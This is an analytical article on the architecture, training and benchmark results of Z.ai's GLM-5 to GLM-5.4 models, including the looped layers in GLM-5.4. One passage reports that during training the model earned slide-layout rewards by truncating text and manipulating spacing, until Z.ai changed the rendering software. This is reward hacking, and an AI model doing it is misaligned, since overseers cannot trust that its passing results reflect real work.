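In the second stage, Z.ai trained the model as an agent in software projects, on the command line and in web search. For the software tasks, it built more than 10,000 working environments from real GitHub issues in nine programming languages. Each environment contains tests that fail until someone fixes the issue, and others that already pass and must keep passing.

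The third stage covered general qualities such as factual accuracy, tone and translation. Z.ai included answers by human experts in this stage because models that learn only from model output tend to become wordy and formulaic. Each stage can weaken what the model learned earlier, so Z.ai ended training with distillation. The model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that saved copies of itself from the earlier stages gave to each token.

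In agent training, one attempt at a software task may take minutes and another hours, so most of the chips stand idle if the system waits for the slowest attempt before each update. This problem hardly arises when training on maths problems. To keep its chips busy, Z.ai split the work between two groups of them. The first runs agents continuously, with more than 1,000 attempts in progress at once. The second updates the model whenever enough attempts have finished, and periodically sends the new weights to the first.

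The drawback is that a long attempt may begin under one version of the model and end under another, so the training learns from actions that the current model might no longer take. Z.ai handles this token by token. The system records the probability that the model gave each token when it wrote it, and later computes

*r* = probability under the current model / recorded probability

A token counts in training only if *r* falls within a set range around 1. The system also throws out whole attempts that started too many versions ago or failed because the test environment crashed. It stores the original tokens rather than the text, since splitting the text into tokens again can give different boundaries and assign the reward to the wrong action.

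When Z.ai trained the model to lay out presentation slides, the model sometimes earned rewards without laying them out properly. It satisfied the layout rules by cutting off text that was too long or by manipulating the spacing. Z.ai closed these loopholes by changing the software that displays the slides.

### The chips behind GLM-5

GLM-5's technical report does not support the claim in TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) that the model was "trained entirely on Huawei Ascend chips". The claim would be important if true, because it would mean that US export restrictions had not stopped a Chinese company from training a leading open model on domestic hardware alone. The report's chapter on Chinese chips is about running the finished model, which Z.ai adapted to seven Chinese platforms, including Huawei's. To fit GLM-5 on a single Huawei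 Atlas machine, the engineers stored the experts at four bits per parameter, which brings the whole model to a little under 400 gigabytes.

The report does not name the chips used for training. One of the selection routines that damaged reinforcement learning was written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so at least some of those trials probably ran on Nvidia hardware. This is weak evidence about the main training run, but there is even less evidence for the claim about Huawei.

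### The coding models from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3

GLM-5 solved 77.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real issues in open-source software. GLM-4.7 had solved 73.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest rival in Z.ai's comparison, 80.9%. The benchmark's tasks had been public for more than two years, so they may have been included in training data. SWE-rebench avoids this problem by continuously collecting new issues. On its January 2026 tasks, GLM-5 solved 42.1% and GLM-4.7 41.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. With five attempts per task, GLM-5 did worse than GLM-4.7, solving 50.0% against 56.3%.

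In one of the team's own tests, GLM-5 had to make a chain of connected changes to the same codebase, where a mistake in one step could break later ones. It completed 52.3% of these tasks, up from GLM-4.7's 43.0% but below Claude Opus 4.5's 61.6%. The team focused its next release on long chains of work.

Later models have surpassed all the scores in this table and the rival models mentioned here. SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder. NL2Repo tests whether a model can build a whole codebase from a written description, Terminal-Bench tests command-line tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge in many fields.

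| Score (%) | GLM-5 (February) | GLM-5.1 (April) | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.3 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.1 | 58.4 | 62.1 | – |
| NL2Repo | 35.9 | 42.7 | 48.9 | 58.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | – | 62.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.4 | 52.3 | 54.7 | 62.5 |

Z.ai ran these tests itself and changed some settings between releases, so small differences in the table mean little. The overall rise is too large for that to explain, and the number of parameters stayed nearly constant.

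GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026. Its configuration file is identical to GLM-5's except for a software library's version number, so its gains over GLM-5 came from further training. Z.ai says earlier models improve quickly with familiar techniques and then get stuck, even when given more time. GLM-5.1 can work on one task for up to eight hours, according to *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach*.

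In Z.ai's main demonstration, GLM-5.1 had to build a vector database, a program that finds the stored items most similar to a query. The model received an outline of the program in Rust with the important functions left empty, and could edit, compile, test and measure it any number of times. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* gives the previous best result as 3,547 queries per second, by Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 reached 21,500 after 655 rounds and more than 6,000 tool calls.

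In most rounds the model made small adjustments, and the large gains came when it changed its approach. Around round 90, it switched from searching all the data to grouping similar items and searching only the relevant groups. Around round 240, it added a rough sorting before the precise one. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* reports that Z.ai counted six such changes. In another eight-hour run, GLM-5.1 built a Linux-style desktop as a web application, with a file browser, a terminal and games, by reviewing its work after each round.

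These are single successful runs that the company chose to show, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model succeeds. In a test of making existing machine-learning code run faster, GLM-5.1 achieved an average speed-up of 3.6 times, but the strongest competitor achieved a larger one. GLM-5.1 scored 58.4% on SWE-bench Pro, higher than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its reasoning hardly changed from GLM-5. It scored 86.2% on the graduate science questions of GPQA-Diamond, compared with 86.0% for GLM-5.

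GLM-5.2 followed in June with a context window of a million tokens and two levels of reasoning effort, high and max. It improved on GLM-5.1 by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but by fewer than four on SWE-bench Pro. Its Terminal-Bench score was within four points of Claude Opus 4.8's.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a launch covered in TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The company changed only the post-training, the stages after the base model, and added a third effort level, low. Z.ai reports a score 50% higher than GLM-5.2's on its in-house Z.ai Code Bench and a large gain in finding and exploiting security flaws. It attributes the progress to training tasks that "look less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert ...", as quoted by Constellation Research.

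Outsiders cannot check a private benchmark, but public benchmarks also show an improvement. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the score rose from 46.2% to 66.9%, according to the model card *GLM-5.3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 69.7%. Z.ai calls GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for coding, but in the card's own table, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores slightly higher on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. On two other benchmarks, Z.ai considered some of the official checks against cheating faulty and replaced them with a language model that looked for cheating.

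The most convincing result comes from an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, which tested the models on GDPval-AA v2, a set of professional tasks scored on a chess-like rating scale. GLM-5.3 scored 1,769, compared with 1,508 for GLM-5.2 and 1,743 for Fable 5. GLM-5.3 improved this much over GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, so a higher score for a later GLM model would not necessarily come from its architecture.

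### The base model of GLM-5.4

According to Maier, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.4 started from the GLM-5 base model. This seems odd at first, because GLM-5.3 was the newest model at the time and its model card lists the same base as GLM-5.2, not GLM-5.

The two statements are compatible, because GLM-5.2's base is almost certainly a modified version of GLM-5's. The models have the same dimensions, Z.ai lists both at 744 billion parameters, and their model cards cite the same technical report. The shared indexers and longer context window introduced in June can be added to a trained model, as Z.ai had already done with the indexers themselves. Z.ai has published nothing about a second base model trained from scratch.

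GLM-5.4 therefore descends from the base that Z.ai trained for February's release, not from the finished GLM-5.3. Its 26 layers before the loop, 28 in it and 24 after it add up to 78, which matches the base. It is unclear whether Z.ai started from the original February version or the one it had modified for GLM-5.2. The second seems more likely, because GLM-5.4 also handles a million tokens and starting from the February version would have meant repeating the work of extending the context.

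GLM-5.4 needed its own post-training. Z.ai could reuse the tasks and environments from GLM-5.3, but not the weight changes that came from training on them. Any difference between the two models therefore reflects both the loop and the different training.

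## June to November 2026: a million tokens of context, then images

GLM-5.2 introduced the million-token context window in June 2026, and the flagship models since then have kept it. Image input reached the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash in August. GLM-5.4, released in November, is the first flagship GLM model to accept images.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Input | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
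| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | Text | 200,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Text | 1 million |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Text | 1 million |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August | Text, images, video, files | 1 million |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Text, images | 1 million |

### How GLM-5.2 made a million tokens affordable

With sparse attention, each layer attends to at most 2,048 tokens, but GLM-5's indexers still score every earlier token. At a million tokens of context, the indexers do far more arithmetic than the rest of the model.

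GLM-5's published dimensions are enough for a rough estimate. Scoring one earlier token takes 4,096 multiplications, and a full window holds 1,048,576 tokens. To produce one more token at the end of a full window, the model needs about this many multiplications:

| | GLM-5: one indexer per layer | GLM-5.2: one indexer per four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the earlier tokens | 335 billion | 86 billion |
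| Attention to the selected tokens | 11 billion | 11 billion |
| Active parameters | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| Total | 386 billion | 137 billion |

Z.ai calls the design in the right-hand column IndexShare. The four layers that share an indexer attend to the same selection, each with its own queries, keys and values. The estimate gives a 2.8-fold saving, close to the 2.9-fold reduction that *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* reports. For a shorter context of 200,000 tokens, the same arithmetic gives only a 1.7-fold saving, so there was less reason to make the change for GLM-5.

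Sharing relies on neighbouring layers needing much the same tokens. If the shared indexer ranks a line of code too low, the third layer in a group cannot attend to that line, even if it would have been useful there.

IndexShare saves much less memory than computation. Each indexer stores a key of 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, 78 indexers would need about 20 gigabytes for a million tokens, while the remaining 20 indexers need about 5 gigabytes. The main cache still takes up about 90 gigabytes because every layer keeps its own entries. The memory needed for one user's full context window therefore falls only from roughly 110 gigabytes to 95.

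GLM-5.2 also generates text faster. Z.ai improved the extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts runs of predicted tokens up to 20% longer than before.

A model also needs training on long inputs to use them well. GLM-5's base training ended with inputs of up to 200,000 tokens. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai added "months of specialized training" for coding agents, according to its developer guide *GLM-5.2*. This training covered large implementation projects, automated research and performance optimisation. The guide does not give the amount of data or the length of the inputs.

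### Accepting a million tokens and reasoning over them

A million-token context window means that a model can accept a million tokens of input, but not necessarily that it uses them well. Z.ai makes this distinction too, and describes GLM-5.2's window as "truly usable".

The company's evidence comes from FrontierSWE, PostTrainBench and SWE-Marathon, three benchmarks of long coding and research tasks. GLM-5.2 ranked highest among open models on all three, and on FrontierSWE it finished 1% behind Claude Opus 4.8, a leading closed model at the time. These results are good but only indirect evidence about the window. A coding agent can work for hours without filling a million tokens, because it can search for the files it needs, take notes and summarise its earlier work. A model that writes better code will also score higher, regardless of how well it retrieves distant text.

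A direct test would place related facts far apart in inputs of, say, 100,000, 500,000 and a million tokens, ask questions that depend on all the facts, and plot accuracy against input length. Z.ai's guide doesn't include such a plot. GLM-5's sparse attention did well in tests with 128,000-token inputs, but those inputs would fill only about an eighth of the new window, and Z.ai ran the tests before it introduced shared indexers.

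Some loss seems likely at full length. Each layer reads about 1% of the context at 200,000 tokens but only 0.2% at a million, so the indexer has to make a much finer selection. Because layers share indexers, the choice is narrower still. For each token the model writes, the twenty indexers can select at most 20 × 2,048 = 40,960 different tokens, or about 4% of a full window. Z.ai's guide calls the million-token context "lossless", which is true only in the sense that the unselected tokens stay in the cache.

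This limit is less severe than it sounds, because the hidden state of a selected token already carries information from the text before it. One well-chosen token can therefore represent a whole passage. The model also makes a new selection for every new token, so if it reasons in writing for thousands of tokens, it can use many parts of the context in turn. The difficult cases are probably questions that depend on many scattered details at once, such as whether any of 3,000 functions breaks a rule.

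GLM-5.4's second pass reuses the tokens that the indexers selected in the first, according to Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026), a French summary of the launch. Looping therefore doesn't change the selection, but it could help the model draw conclusions from those tokens. There is some evidence for this from a 30-billion-parameter experimental model, which improved from 40.33 to 47.67 on AA-LCR after Z.ai added a loop. AA-LCR is Artificial Analysis's test of how well a model combines information from long documents. But its document sets average about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of GLM-5.4's context window, and Z.ai published no score for GLM-5.4 itself at the launch.

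### How a language model takes in an image

A transformer works on lists of numbers, and only its embedding step requires text. To add images, a developer needs a second way to produce these lists. Z.ai's older GLM-4.5V model consists of a vision encoder, an adapter and a language model, according to Barchart's copy of the company announcement.

Suppose a user uploads a screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. The software cuts it into small squares, called patches. With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, a common size, each one consists of 588 numbers, since every pixel has a value for red, green and blue. If *x*ₚ is the list of numbers in patch *p*, the encoder starts with

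*v*ₚ = *W* *x*ₚ + position of *p*

where *W* is a learned matrix. The encoder is a transformer too, with layers of its own. Its attention usually runs in all directions, so a patch at the top of the picture can draw on one at the bottom, whereas a text token draws only on what came before it. After the last layer, *v*ₚ no longer describes only a few coloured pixels. It might describe part of the word "Total" at the bottom of a price list.

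The adapter then converts the results into a form the language model can use. It often merges four neighbouring patches into one token, and a small network turns each merged patch into a list of numbers as long as the language model's hidden states (6,144 in GLM-5). The software inserts these image tokens into the sequence where the user placed the picture. The language model then handles them like text tokens, so they have keys and values in the cache and the indexers can select them.

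The language model receives the picture only through the encoder. If the encoder blurs a small label or misses a thin line, the model cannot recover it by reasoning. Screenshots are hard to encode because they contain a lot of small text, and the fault a user wants to fix may be a shift of a few pixels.

Before Z.ai gave its flagship image input, it built GLM-5V-Turbo, which its guide describes as the company's first multimodal foundation model for coding. The model accepted text, images, video and files, and had a context window of 200,000 tokens. Z.ai developed a new encoder for it, CogViT, to capture fine detail. The Decoder reported that the model turned design mock-ups into working code and that Z.ai had trained it on images and text together from the start.

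### GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.ai combined image support with the million-token window in GLM-5.3-Flash, released on 26 August 2026, the date of gen-ai.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). The company calls the model the first natively multimodal one in the GLM-5 series, which is true only if the series excludes GLM-5V-Turbo.

Despite its name, GLM-5.3-Flash is a new base model rather than a reduced version of GLM-5.3. Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens of text and other media. It has 45 language layers and 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, lists 288 experts, with eight used for each token, and a separate 24-layer vision encoder for images and video.

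The largest change is in attention. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* lists 34 layers with linear attention and 11 with sparse attention. A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary, which it updates with every token it reads, instead of storing an entry for each one. Its memory use is therefore the same after a million tokens as after a thousand, but the summary cannot hold every detail of a long text. When Z.ai tried linear attention during the development of GLM-5, it beat the standard version on some measures but was worse at retrieving fine details, according to BestHub's *Inside GLM-5*. The 11 sparse layers can still look up individual tokens.

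Z.ai also reduced the computation done by the indexers in these layers, with a method it calls IndexPool. It combines the indexer keys of four tokens into one weighted average, so at a million tokens an indexer compares its queries with about 262,000 keys. The earlier IndexShare method saved computation across layers rather than across tokens.

In its developer guide *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai reports that the model's average attention computation and key-value cache per layer are smaller than GLM-5.3's by factors of 3.01 and 4.44. Most of the memory saving comes from the linear layers. Only 11 of the model's 45 layers store entries for each token, which alone reduces the average cache per layer by a factor of about 4.1 (45/11). The difference between the whole models is larger because GLM-5.3 has 78 layers, which makes its entire cache about 4.44 × 78/45 = 7.7 times as large as Flash's. By the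 estimate above, a full context window would take about 12 gigabytes on Flash, compared with 95 on GLM-5.3.

The smaller cache suits Z.ai's Chinese chips. The company runs GLM-5.3-Flash on tens of thousands of them, divided into three groups. The first encodes images and video, the second reads the prompt, and the third writes the answer token by token. Z.ai can therefore add chips for images without adding any for text. It says it tripled its initial speed on the same hardware, with a cost per token comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia chips.

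GLM-5.3-Flash outperformed the much larger GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks. It solved 63.4% of the tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1, compared with 46.2% for GLM-5.2, though GLM-5.3 did slightly better than both. On AutomationBench, it scored 48.8, compared with 26.2 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai cites a score of 57 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, at a discounted cost of $0.045 per task. The model had already drawn many users during a week of anonymous testing under the name ox-alpha.

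These scores are weak evidence of how accurately the model reads images. Z.ai's aim was "visual coding", in which a model writes a program, looks at the result and corrects it. Many faults in a web page or game show up only on the screen, and the code may still pass every test. Z.ai generated training examples in which the model had to inspect its output and improve it over several rounds. For web pages, it also used reinforcement learning, with other agents operating the finished page as a user would.

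Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence. Its model card, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, includes sample code for sending the model a photograph of a sweet and asking which animal is on it.

### Image input in GLM-5.4

Z.ai trained the GLM-5 base on only text and code, so it must have added GLM-5.4's image input during the continued training that introduced the loop, or after it. It had earlier built GLM-4.5V on a text model, GLM-4.5-Air, in a similar way. GLM-5.3-Flash, by contrast, was trained on images from the beginning.

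Z.ai may have reused the encoder from GLM-5.3-Flash, but this is a guess. Reuse would have saved a good deal of work, and an encoder can work with a different language model if the developer trains a new adapter between them. Mistral, a French language model developer that hosts GLM-5.4, explains the loop in its announcement of the model but does not describe the encoder.

The launch announcement, which Maier noted lacked benchmark scores, gave none for vision either, so it did not establish how well GLM-5.4 reads images. The results for GLM-5.3-Flash do not carry over, because the two models have different bases and different attention. GLM-5.4 might be better than GLM-5.3-Flash at visual coding because it is better at coding, but still be worse at reading small print.

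### Which inputs and limits apply

Published specifications for GLM-5.4 differ. Mistral lists a context of up to a million tokens, output of up to 128,000 tokens, and support for text and images only. The price tracker ModelIndex, in *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), adds video support and lists a maximum output of 943,718 tokens.

The lower output limit is very likely correct. Z.ai's guides give 128,000 tokens for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and Mistral's figure for GLM-5.4 matches them. The tracker, which took its data from OpenRouter, lists 90% of 1,048,576, rounded down. That number probably comes from a formula for the space left in the window rather than from a limit that Z.ai set. Something similar seems to have happened with GLM-5.2, for which the reseller WaveSpeedAI lists 262,144 tokens of output, exactly a quarter of the window.

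It is less clear whether GLM-5.4 accepts video. GLM-5.3-Flash does, so Z.ai has the necessary technology. A host may support fewer kinds of input than the model can handle, so both listings could be correct for the services they describe. Mistral's page is not fully reliable either, since its table gives the total of 750 billion parameters as the active count and a label at the bottom calls the model "text-to-text". Developers can count on image input, but video is worth testing with their chosen host before they build on it.

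The output limit applies to each response, including its chain of thought. An agent produces many responses during a task, so its total output can be much larger. The context window limits the total, because earlier responses become part of the input for later ones unless the coding tool removes or shortens them.

### A screenshot and a large codebase

Suppose an online shop's basket page shows the wrong total. A developer gives GLM-5.4 a screenshot of the page and the shop's entire code, and asks it to find and fix the bug. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the proportions, not measurements of GLM-5.4, which may use a different number of tokens per image.

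| Part | Assumption | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | Typical for a coding agent | 10,000 |
| First screenshot | 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, one token per 28 × 28 pixels | 2,700 |
| Codebase | 60,000 lines of 10 tokens each | 600,000 |
| Reasoning, edits and test results | Spread over many responses | 80,000 |
| Nine more screenshots | One after each attempted fix | 24,200 |
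| **Total** | | **716,900** |

The encoder first turns the screenshot into 69 × 39 = 2,691 image tokens, about as many as 270 lines of code. The language model reads them with the rest of its context. It can work out from the image that the three prices in the basket add up to more than the total below them, and it writes this in its chain of thought. It then has to find the function responsible. As it writes, each indexer scores some 600,000 earlier tokens and selects 2,048 (about 0.3%). If the selection includes the loop that adds up the prices, the model can notice that the loop stops one item early. It changes the line, the coding tool runs the shop again, and a new screenshot shows whether the total is right.

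The whole task fits into the window with about 330,000 tokens to spare. Images account for less than 4% of it, so the codebase is why the task needs a large window. Video would take up a larger share. A one-minute screen recording, sampled once a second with the same number of tokens per image, would take about 160,000 tokens unless the encoder merged similar frames.

Loading all the code is convenient but not always necessary. If the agent searched the codebase first and opened only 5,000 relevant lines, the same task would take about 167,000 tokens, which fits in GLM-5.1's window, and would cost less to run. The larger window is most useful when nobody knows in advance which files matter, or when a change can break code that a search would not have found.

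## November 2026: how GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice

The loop in GLM-5.4 consists of the middle layers of the GLM-5 stack. Maier takes the exact layout from the architecture diagram in Z.ai's post:

| Layers | Passes | Layer runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–26 | 1 | 26 |
| 27–54 | 2 | 56 |
| 55–78 | 1 | 24 |
| **All 78 layers** | | **106** |

GLM-5.4's loop is modest, adding just over a third to the depth it inherited. By comparison, Huginn gets 132 layer runs from eight layers, and Inkling 2 Mini gets 48 from 24. GLM-5.4 is probably not the only flagship model that loops its layers. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discussed rumours that OpenAI's model from around the start of September does too.

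### One token's route through the stack

Suppose the model has just written `return` and should write `total` next. It looks up `return` in its embedding table and sends the hidden state through layers 1 to 26, as GLM-5 does. By then the state might indicate that this token ends a function and that the function adds up prices.

Layers 27 to 54 come next, each with an attention step and then a set of experts. After layer 54, GLM-5.4 goes back to layer 27 and runs the same 28 layers again on the refined state, whereas GLM-5 would continue to layer 55. On the second pass, layer 27 can use what layers 28 to 54 computed about this token, which in an ordinary transformer only the layers above them could use. The state then goes through layers 55 to 78, and the model scores each token in its vocabulary.

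Only the first three layers of GLM-5 have ordinary feed-forward parts, so every looped layer is an expert layer. Each looped layer chooses eight of its 256 experts for a token, then chooses again on the second pass. A token can use between eight and 16 of a layer's experts over both passes, plus the one that every token uses.

Prompt tokens and image tokens also go through the 28 looped layers twice. For all of these tokens, the last 24 layers store keys and values that depend on the result of the second pass. Looping therefore increases the compute needed to process a long prompt, as well as to generate the answer.

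### The extra computation

If all layers cost the same, the second pass adds 28/78, or about 36%, to the computation per token.

GLM-5's dimensions give nearly the same figure. In each layer, a token uses nine experts with about 340 million parameters in total, and attention adds about 170 million. Running 28 layers a second time would add roughly 14 billion to GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters, so GLM-5.4 would apply about 54 billion parameters to each token, counting the looped ones twice. This assumes that the dimensions stayed the same, because Z.ai did not disclose the number of active parameters at launch, according to Le Fil IA.

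The 36% is a rough figure. The output matrix and the first three layers require different amounts of arithmetic than the other layers, though this hardly matters. The second pass also skips the scoring of earlier tokens, which takes up most of the arithmetic in a very long context. Speed also depends on the time chips spend moving data, not just on arithmetic.

The loop doesn't reduce this movement, since the chips normally read the looped weights twice, but it does reduce the memory needed to store the model. One expert layer of GLM-5 holds 257 experts with about 9.7 billion parameters in total. If Z.ai had added 28 new layers instead of repeating old ones, their experts alone would have added 272 billion parameters and brought the model to more than a trillion. At one byte per parameter, looping saves around 270 gigabytes.

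Running layers twice also increases traffic between chips, which Z.ai had tried to limit by making GLM-5 shallower than GLM-4.5. GLM-5 exchanges data with the experts' chips 75 times per token, while GLM-5.4 does so 103 times, which undoes that reduction. Each exchange also carries more data than in GLM-4.5, because GLM-5.4 keeps GLM-5's wider layers.

### Gates that limit how much each pass writes

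The simplest way to loop a trained model is to feed the output of layer 54 directly back into layer 27. When Z.ai did this, the numbers in the hidden states grew sharply with each pass. 송 (2026) explains in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that the later layers then received values outside the range they had received in training.

The hidden state tends to grow because each transformer layer adds something to it. For example, if the state has a size of 100 when it enters layer 27 and 160 when it leaves layer 54, a second pass that adds the same amount brings it to 220. Layer 55 then receives a state of size 220, although it was trained on states of about 160. Transformers usually rescale a state before a layer uses it, but this only partly solves the problem, because what layers 55 to 78 add is still tuned to a state of size 160 and so has less influence on one of size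 220.

Z.ai's solution is a gate, a small learned component that sets how much of a pass's result goes into the hidden state. Each token has its own gate value in each pass. The simplest update rule that fits this description (Z.ai's own formula may be more elaborate) is

*h*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *g*ᵢ · (*F*(*h*ᵢ₋₁) − *h*ᵢ₋₁) for *i* = 1, 2

Here *h*₀ is the state after layer 26, and *F*(*h*) is the output of layers 27 to 54 when their input is *h*. The difference in brackets is what the 28 layers add. The gate *g*ᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates for each token. A pass replaces the old state completely when the gate is 1, as in Z.ai's failed version, and leaves it unchanged when the gate is 0.

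After training, the two passes behaved differently. Z.ai reports that the first writes cautiously and builds up context, while the second writes its full update. With *g*₁ = 0.2 and *g*₂ = 1, the state in the example would grow from 100 to 112 in the first pass and then to 172 in the second, not far from the 160 that layer 55 is used to. (This treats all the additions as pointing in the same direction, which exaggerates the growth in both cases.)

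This pattern may also suit a converted model because it keeps the model close to its base. Under the rule, if *g*₁ is 0 and *g*₂ is 1, the first pass changes nothing and the second computes *F*(*h*₀), which is what GLM-5 computed without a loop. If the first pass instead makes a small change, the second pass starts from a slightly different state, and the layers after the loop still receive input similar to what they received in GLM-5. Training can then increase the change wherever this improves the predictions.

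According to Z.ai, the first pass writes more on harder tokens. This is desirable, since an easy token such as a closing bracket needs little extra processing. Unlike halting in the Universal Transformer, however, the gates save no computation. Every token goes through both passes in full, and a gate value near zero means the model discards most of what the first pass computed.

### A second pass without a second cache

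A straightforward loop would store separate keys and values for each pass. This would double the key-value cache of the 28 looped layers and increase the model's whole cache by 36%. Maier and 송 both describe the result as a doubling of memory, which is true only of the looped layers.

That is still a lot in a context of a million tokens. Each of GLM-5's cache entries takes up 1,152 bytes, at two bytes per number. For a full window of 1,048,576 tokens, this gives:

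| Extra memory for the second pass | Per looped layer | All 28 looped layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full second cache | 1.21 gigabytes | 33.8 gigabytes |
| Cache for the last 128 tokens | 147 kilobytes | 4.1 megabytes |

GLM-5.4 uses the smaller version. In the second pass, attention reuses the first pass's cache entries for the selected earlier tokens. The model stores new second-pass entries only for a sliding window of the latest 128 tokens, according to Z.ai's diagram. At the full length of 1,048,576 tokens, this makes the second-pass cache 8,192 times smaller than a full one. For a 10,000-token prompt, it is only 78 times smaller, because the full cache would shrink to 323 megabytes while the window stays the same size.

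If a group of chips has 1,000 gigabytes free for caches, it can hold ten sessions with full windows, since each needs about 94 gigabytes for the main cache and 5 for the indexers' keys. With a full second cache, only seven would fit. 송 reports that Z.ai describes the load at a million tokens as manageable compared with GLM-5.3, and the arithmetic supports this for memory.

The saving limits the information that the second pass has about the text. Suppose layer 40 is processing `return` for the second time. It computes a new query from the refined hidden state and compares it with second-pass keys for the last 128 tokens, or about 12 lines of code. For everything further back, it has only the keys and values from the first pass. If the second pass computed something important about a line 500 tokens ago, layer 40 cannot retrieve it.

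Layers 55 to 78 have ordinary caches and compute their keys and values after both passes. A later token can therefore still find the results of the second pass in these 24 layers, however far back they are, but the looped layers cannot build on them.

Loops in earlier research had no such restriction. The proof by Saunshi and colleagues about adding up *n* elements relied on each pass combining results that the previous pass had left throughout the sequence. GLM-5.4 does this fully only within its short window. For distant text, its second pass mainly processes the current token further.

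The gates may reduce the harm from using old entries in place of the missing ones. If the first pass writes little, a token's hidden state at layer 40 is much the same in both passes, and so are its keys and values, which makes the old entries good substitutes. The first pass writes more on hard tokens, so the substitutes are probably worst where the loop could help most.

### One selection of earlier tokens for both passes

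Sparse attention raises a similar problem, because the second pass would have to run the indexers again to make its own selection of earlier tokens. GLM-5.4 instead reuses the first pass's selection.

The saving depends on the length of the context. GLM-5.2 already shares one indexer among four layers, so if GLM-5.4 does the same, the 28 looped layers have seven. At the end of a full window, producing one more token would then take about this many multiplications:

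| Billion multiplications | All 78 layers, run once | Second pass, selection reused | Second pass, new selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the earlier tokens | 86 | 0 | 30 |
| Attention to the selected tokens | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Active parameters | 40 | 14 | 14 |
| **Total** | **137** | **18** | **48** |

At a million tokens, the second pass adds 13% to the arithmetic because it reuses the selection; making a new one would raise that to 35%. At 10,000 tokens, scoring takes almost no arithmetic, so the second pass adds about 35% either way. The loop therefore adds the smallest share of arithmetic in the long contexts for which Z.ai sells the model. A second set of indexer keys would also have taken another 1.9 gigabytes at full context length.

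Z.ai says that reusing the selection works almost as well as selecting again. This is believable because neighbouring layers often choose the same tokens. IndexCache, a study that Raschka cites, found that their selections overlap by 70% to 100%. The comparison is not exact, because 28 layers change a looped layer's input between its two runs, whereas only one layer separates the inputs of neighbouring layers. But the looped layer and its indexer have the same weights both times, and the gate keeps the change small for most tokens.

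Z.ai had also tried the same shortcut on a smaller scale. GLM-5.2 has an additional layer that guesses several tokens ahead. It runs once for each guess with the same weights, so it is a kind of loop. According to SemiAnalysis, its indexer runs only for the first guess, and the later guesses reuse the selection. Before this change, the main model advanced 4.56 tokens at a time on average. Sharing the selection and the cache reduced computation and also improved the guesses, raising the average to 5.10. Two improvements in training and checking raised it further to 5.47. However, a wrong guess in that layer only wastes time because the main model checks it, while nothing checks the second pass of GLM-5.4.

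The second pass can miss a token whose importance becomes clear only during the first. Suppose the function returns `total` after a helper called `apply_discount` has changed it, and the helper's definition is 300,000 tokens further back. The model works out in the first pass that the helper matters, but in the second pass the looped layers can read its definition only if their indexers had already selected it. The chain-following task of Saunshi and colleagues depends on being able to look up newly relevant tokens, because each hop reveals which letter to look up next.

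GLM-5.4 has two ways around the problem. Layers 55 to 78 have their own indexers, which work from the refined hidden state and can select the definition at that point. The model can also mention the helper in its chain of thought and look up the definition at the next token. The problem does not arise in contexts of fewer than 2,048 tokens, because the selection includes every token.

The position of the loop may also be connected to the indexers. SemiAnalysis lists an interval of four and an offset of three among GLM-5.2's settings. If this means that the indexers are in layers 3, 7, 11 and so on, one of them is in layer 27, the first layer of the loop, and the loop covers seven complete groups of four layers. With a different starting point, some looped layers would depend on an indexer outside the loop. This alignment would also be weak evidence that Z.ai converted the version of the base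 it had modified for GLM-5.2, rather than the original from February.

### Converting the GLM-5 base

Z.ai added the loop to the finished GLM-5 base through continued training. It says it did not train a looped model from scratch because a model trained that way performs worse than an ordinary one at equal computation, a deficit that Schwethelm and colleagues also measured.

This means that Z.ai added the loop while training the base model, before reinforcement learning. Le Fil IA, Maier, Faisal (2026) in *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision*, and other launch reports describe this step as continued training from the base. This order is also more sensible, because a model learning to predict text gets a correction from every token. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of many thousand tokens may yield a single reward, which is a slow way to teach 28 layers to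 work with unfamiliar input. Z.ai may well have kept adjusting the gates during reinforcement learning, since the loop has to run then too.

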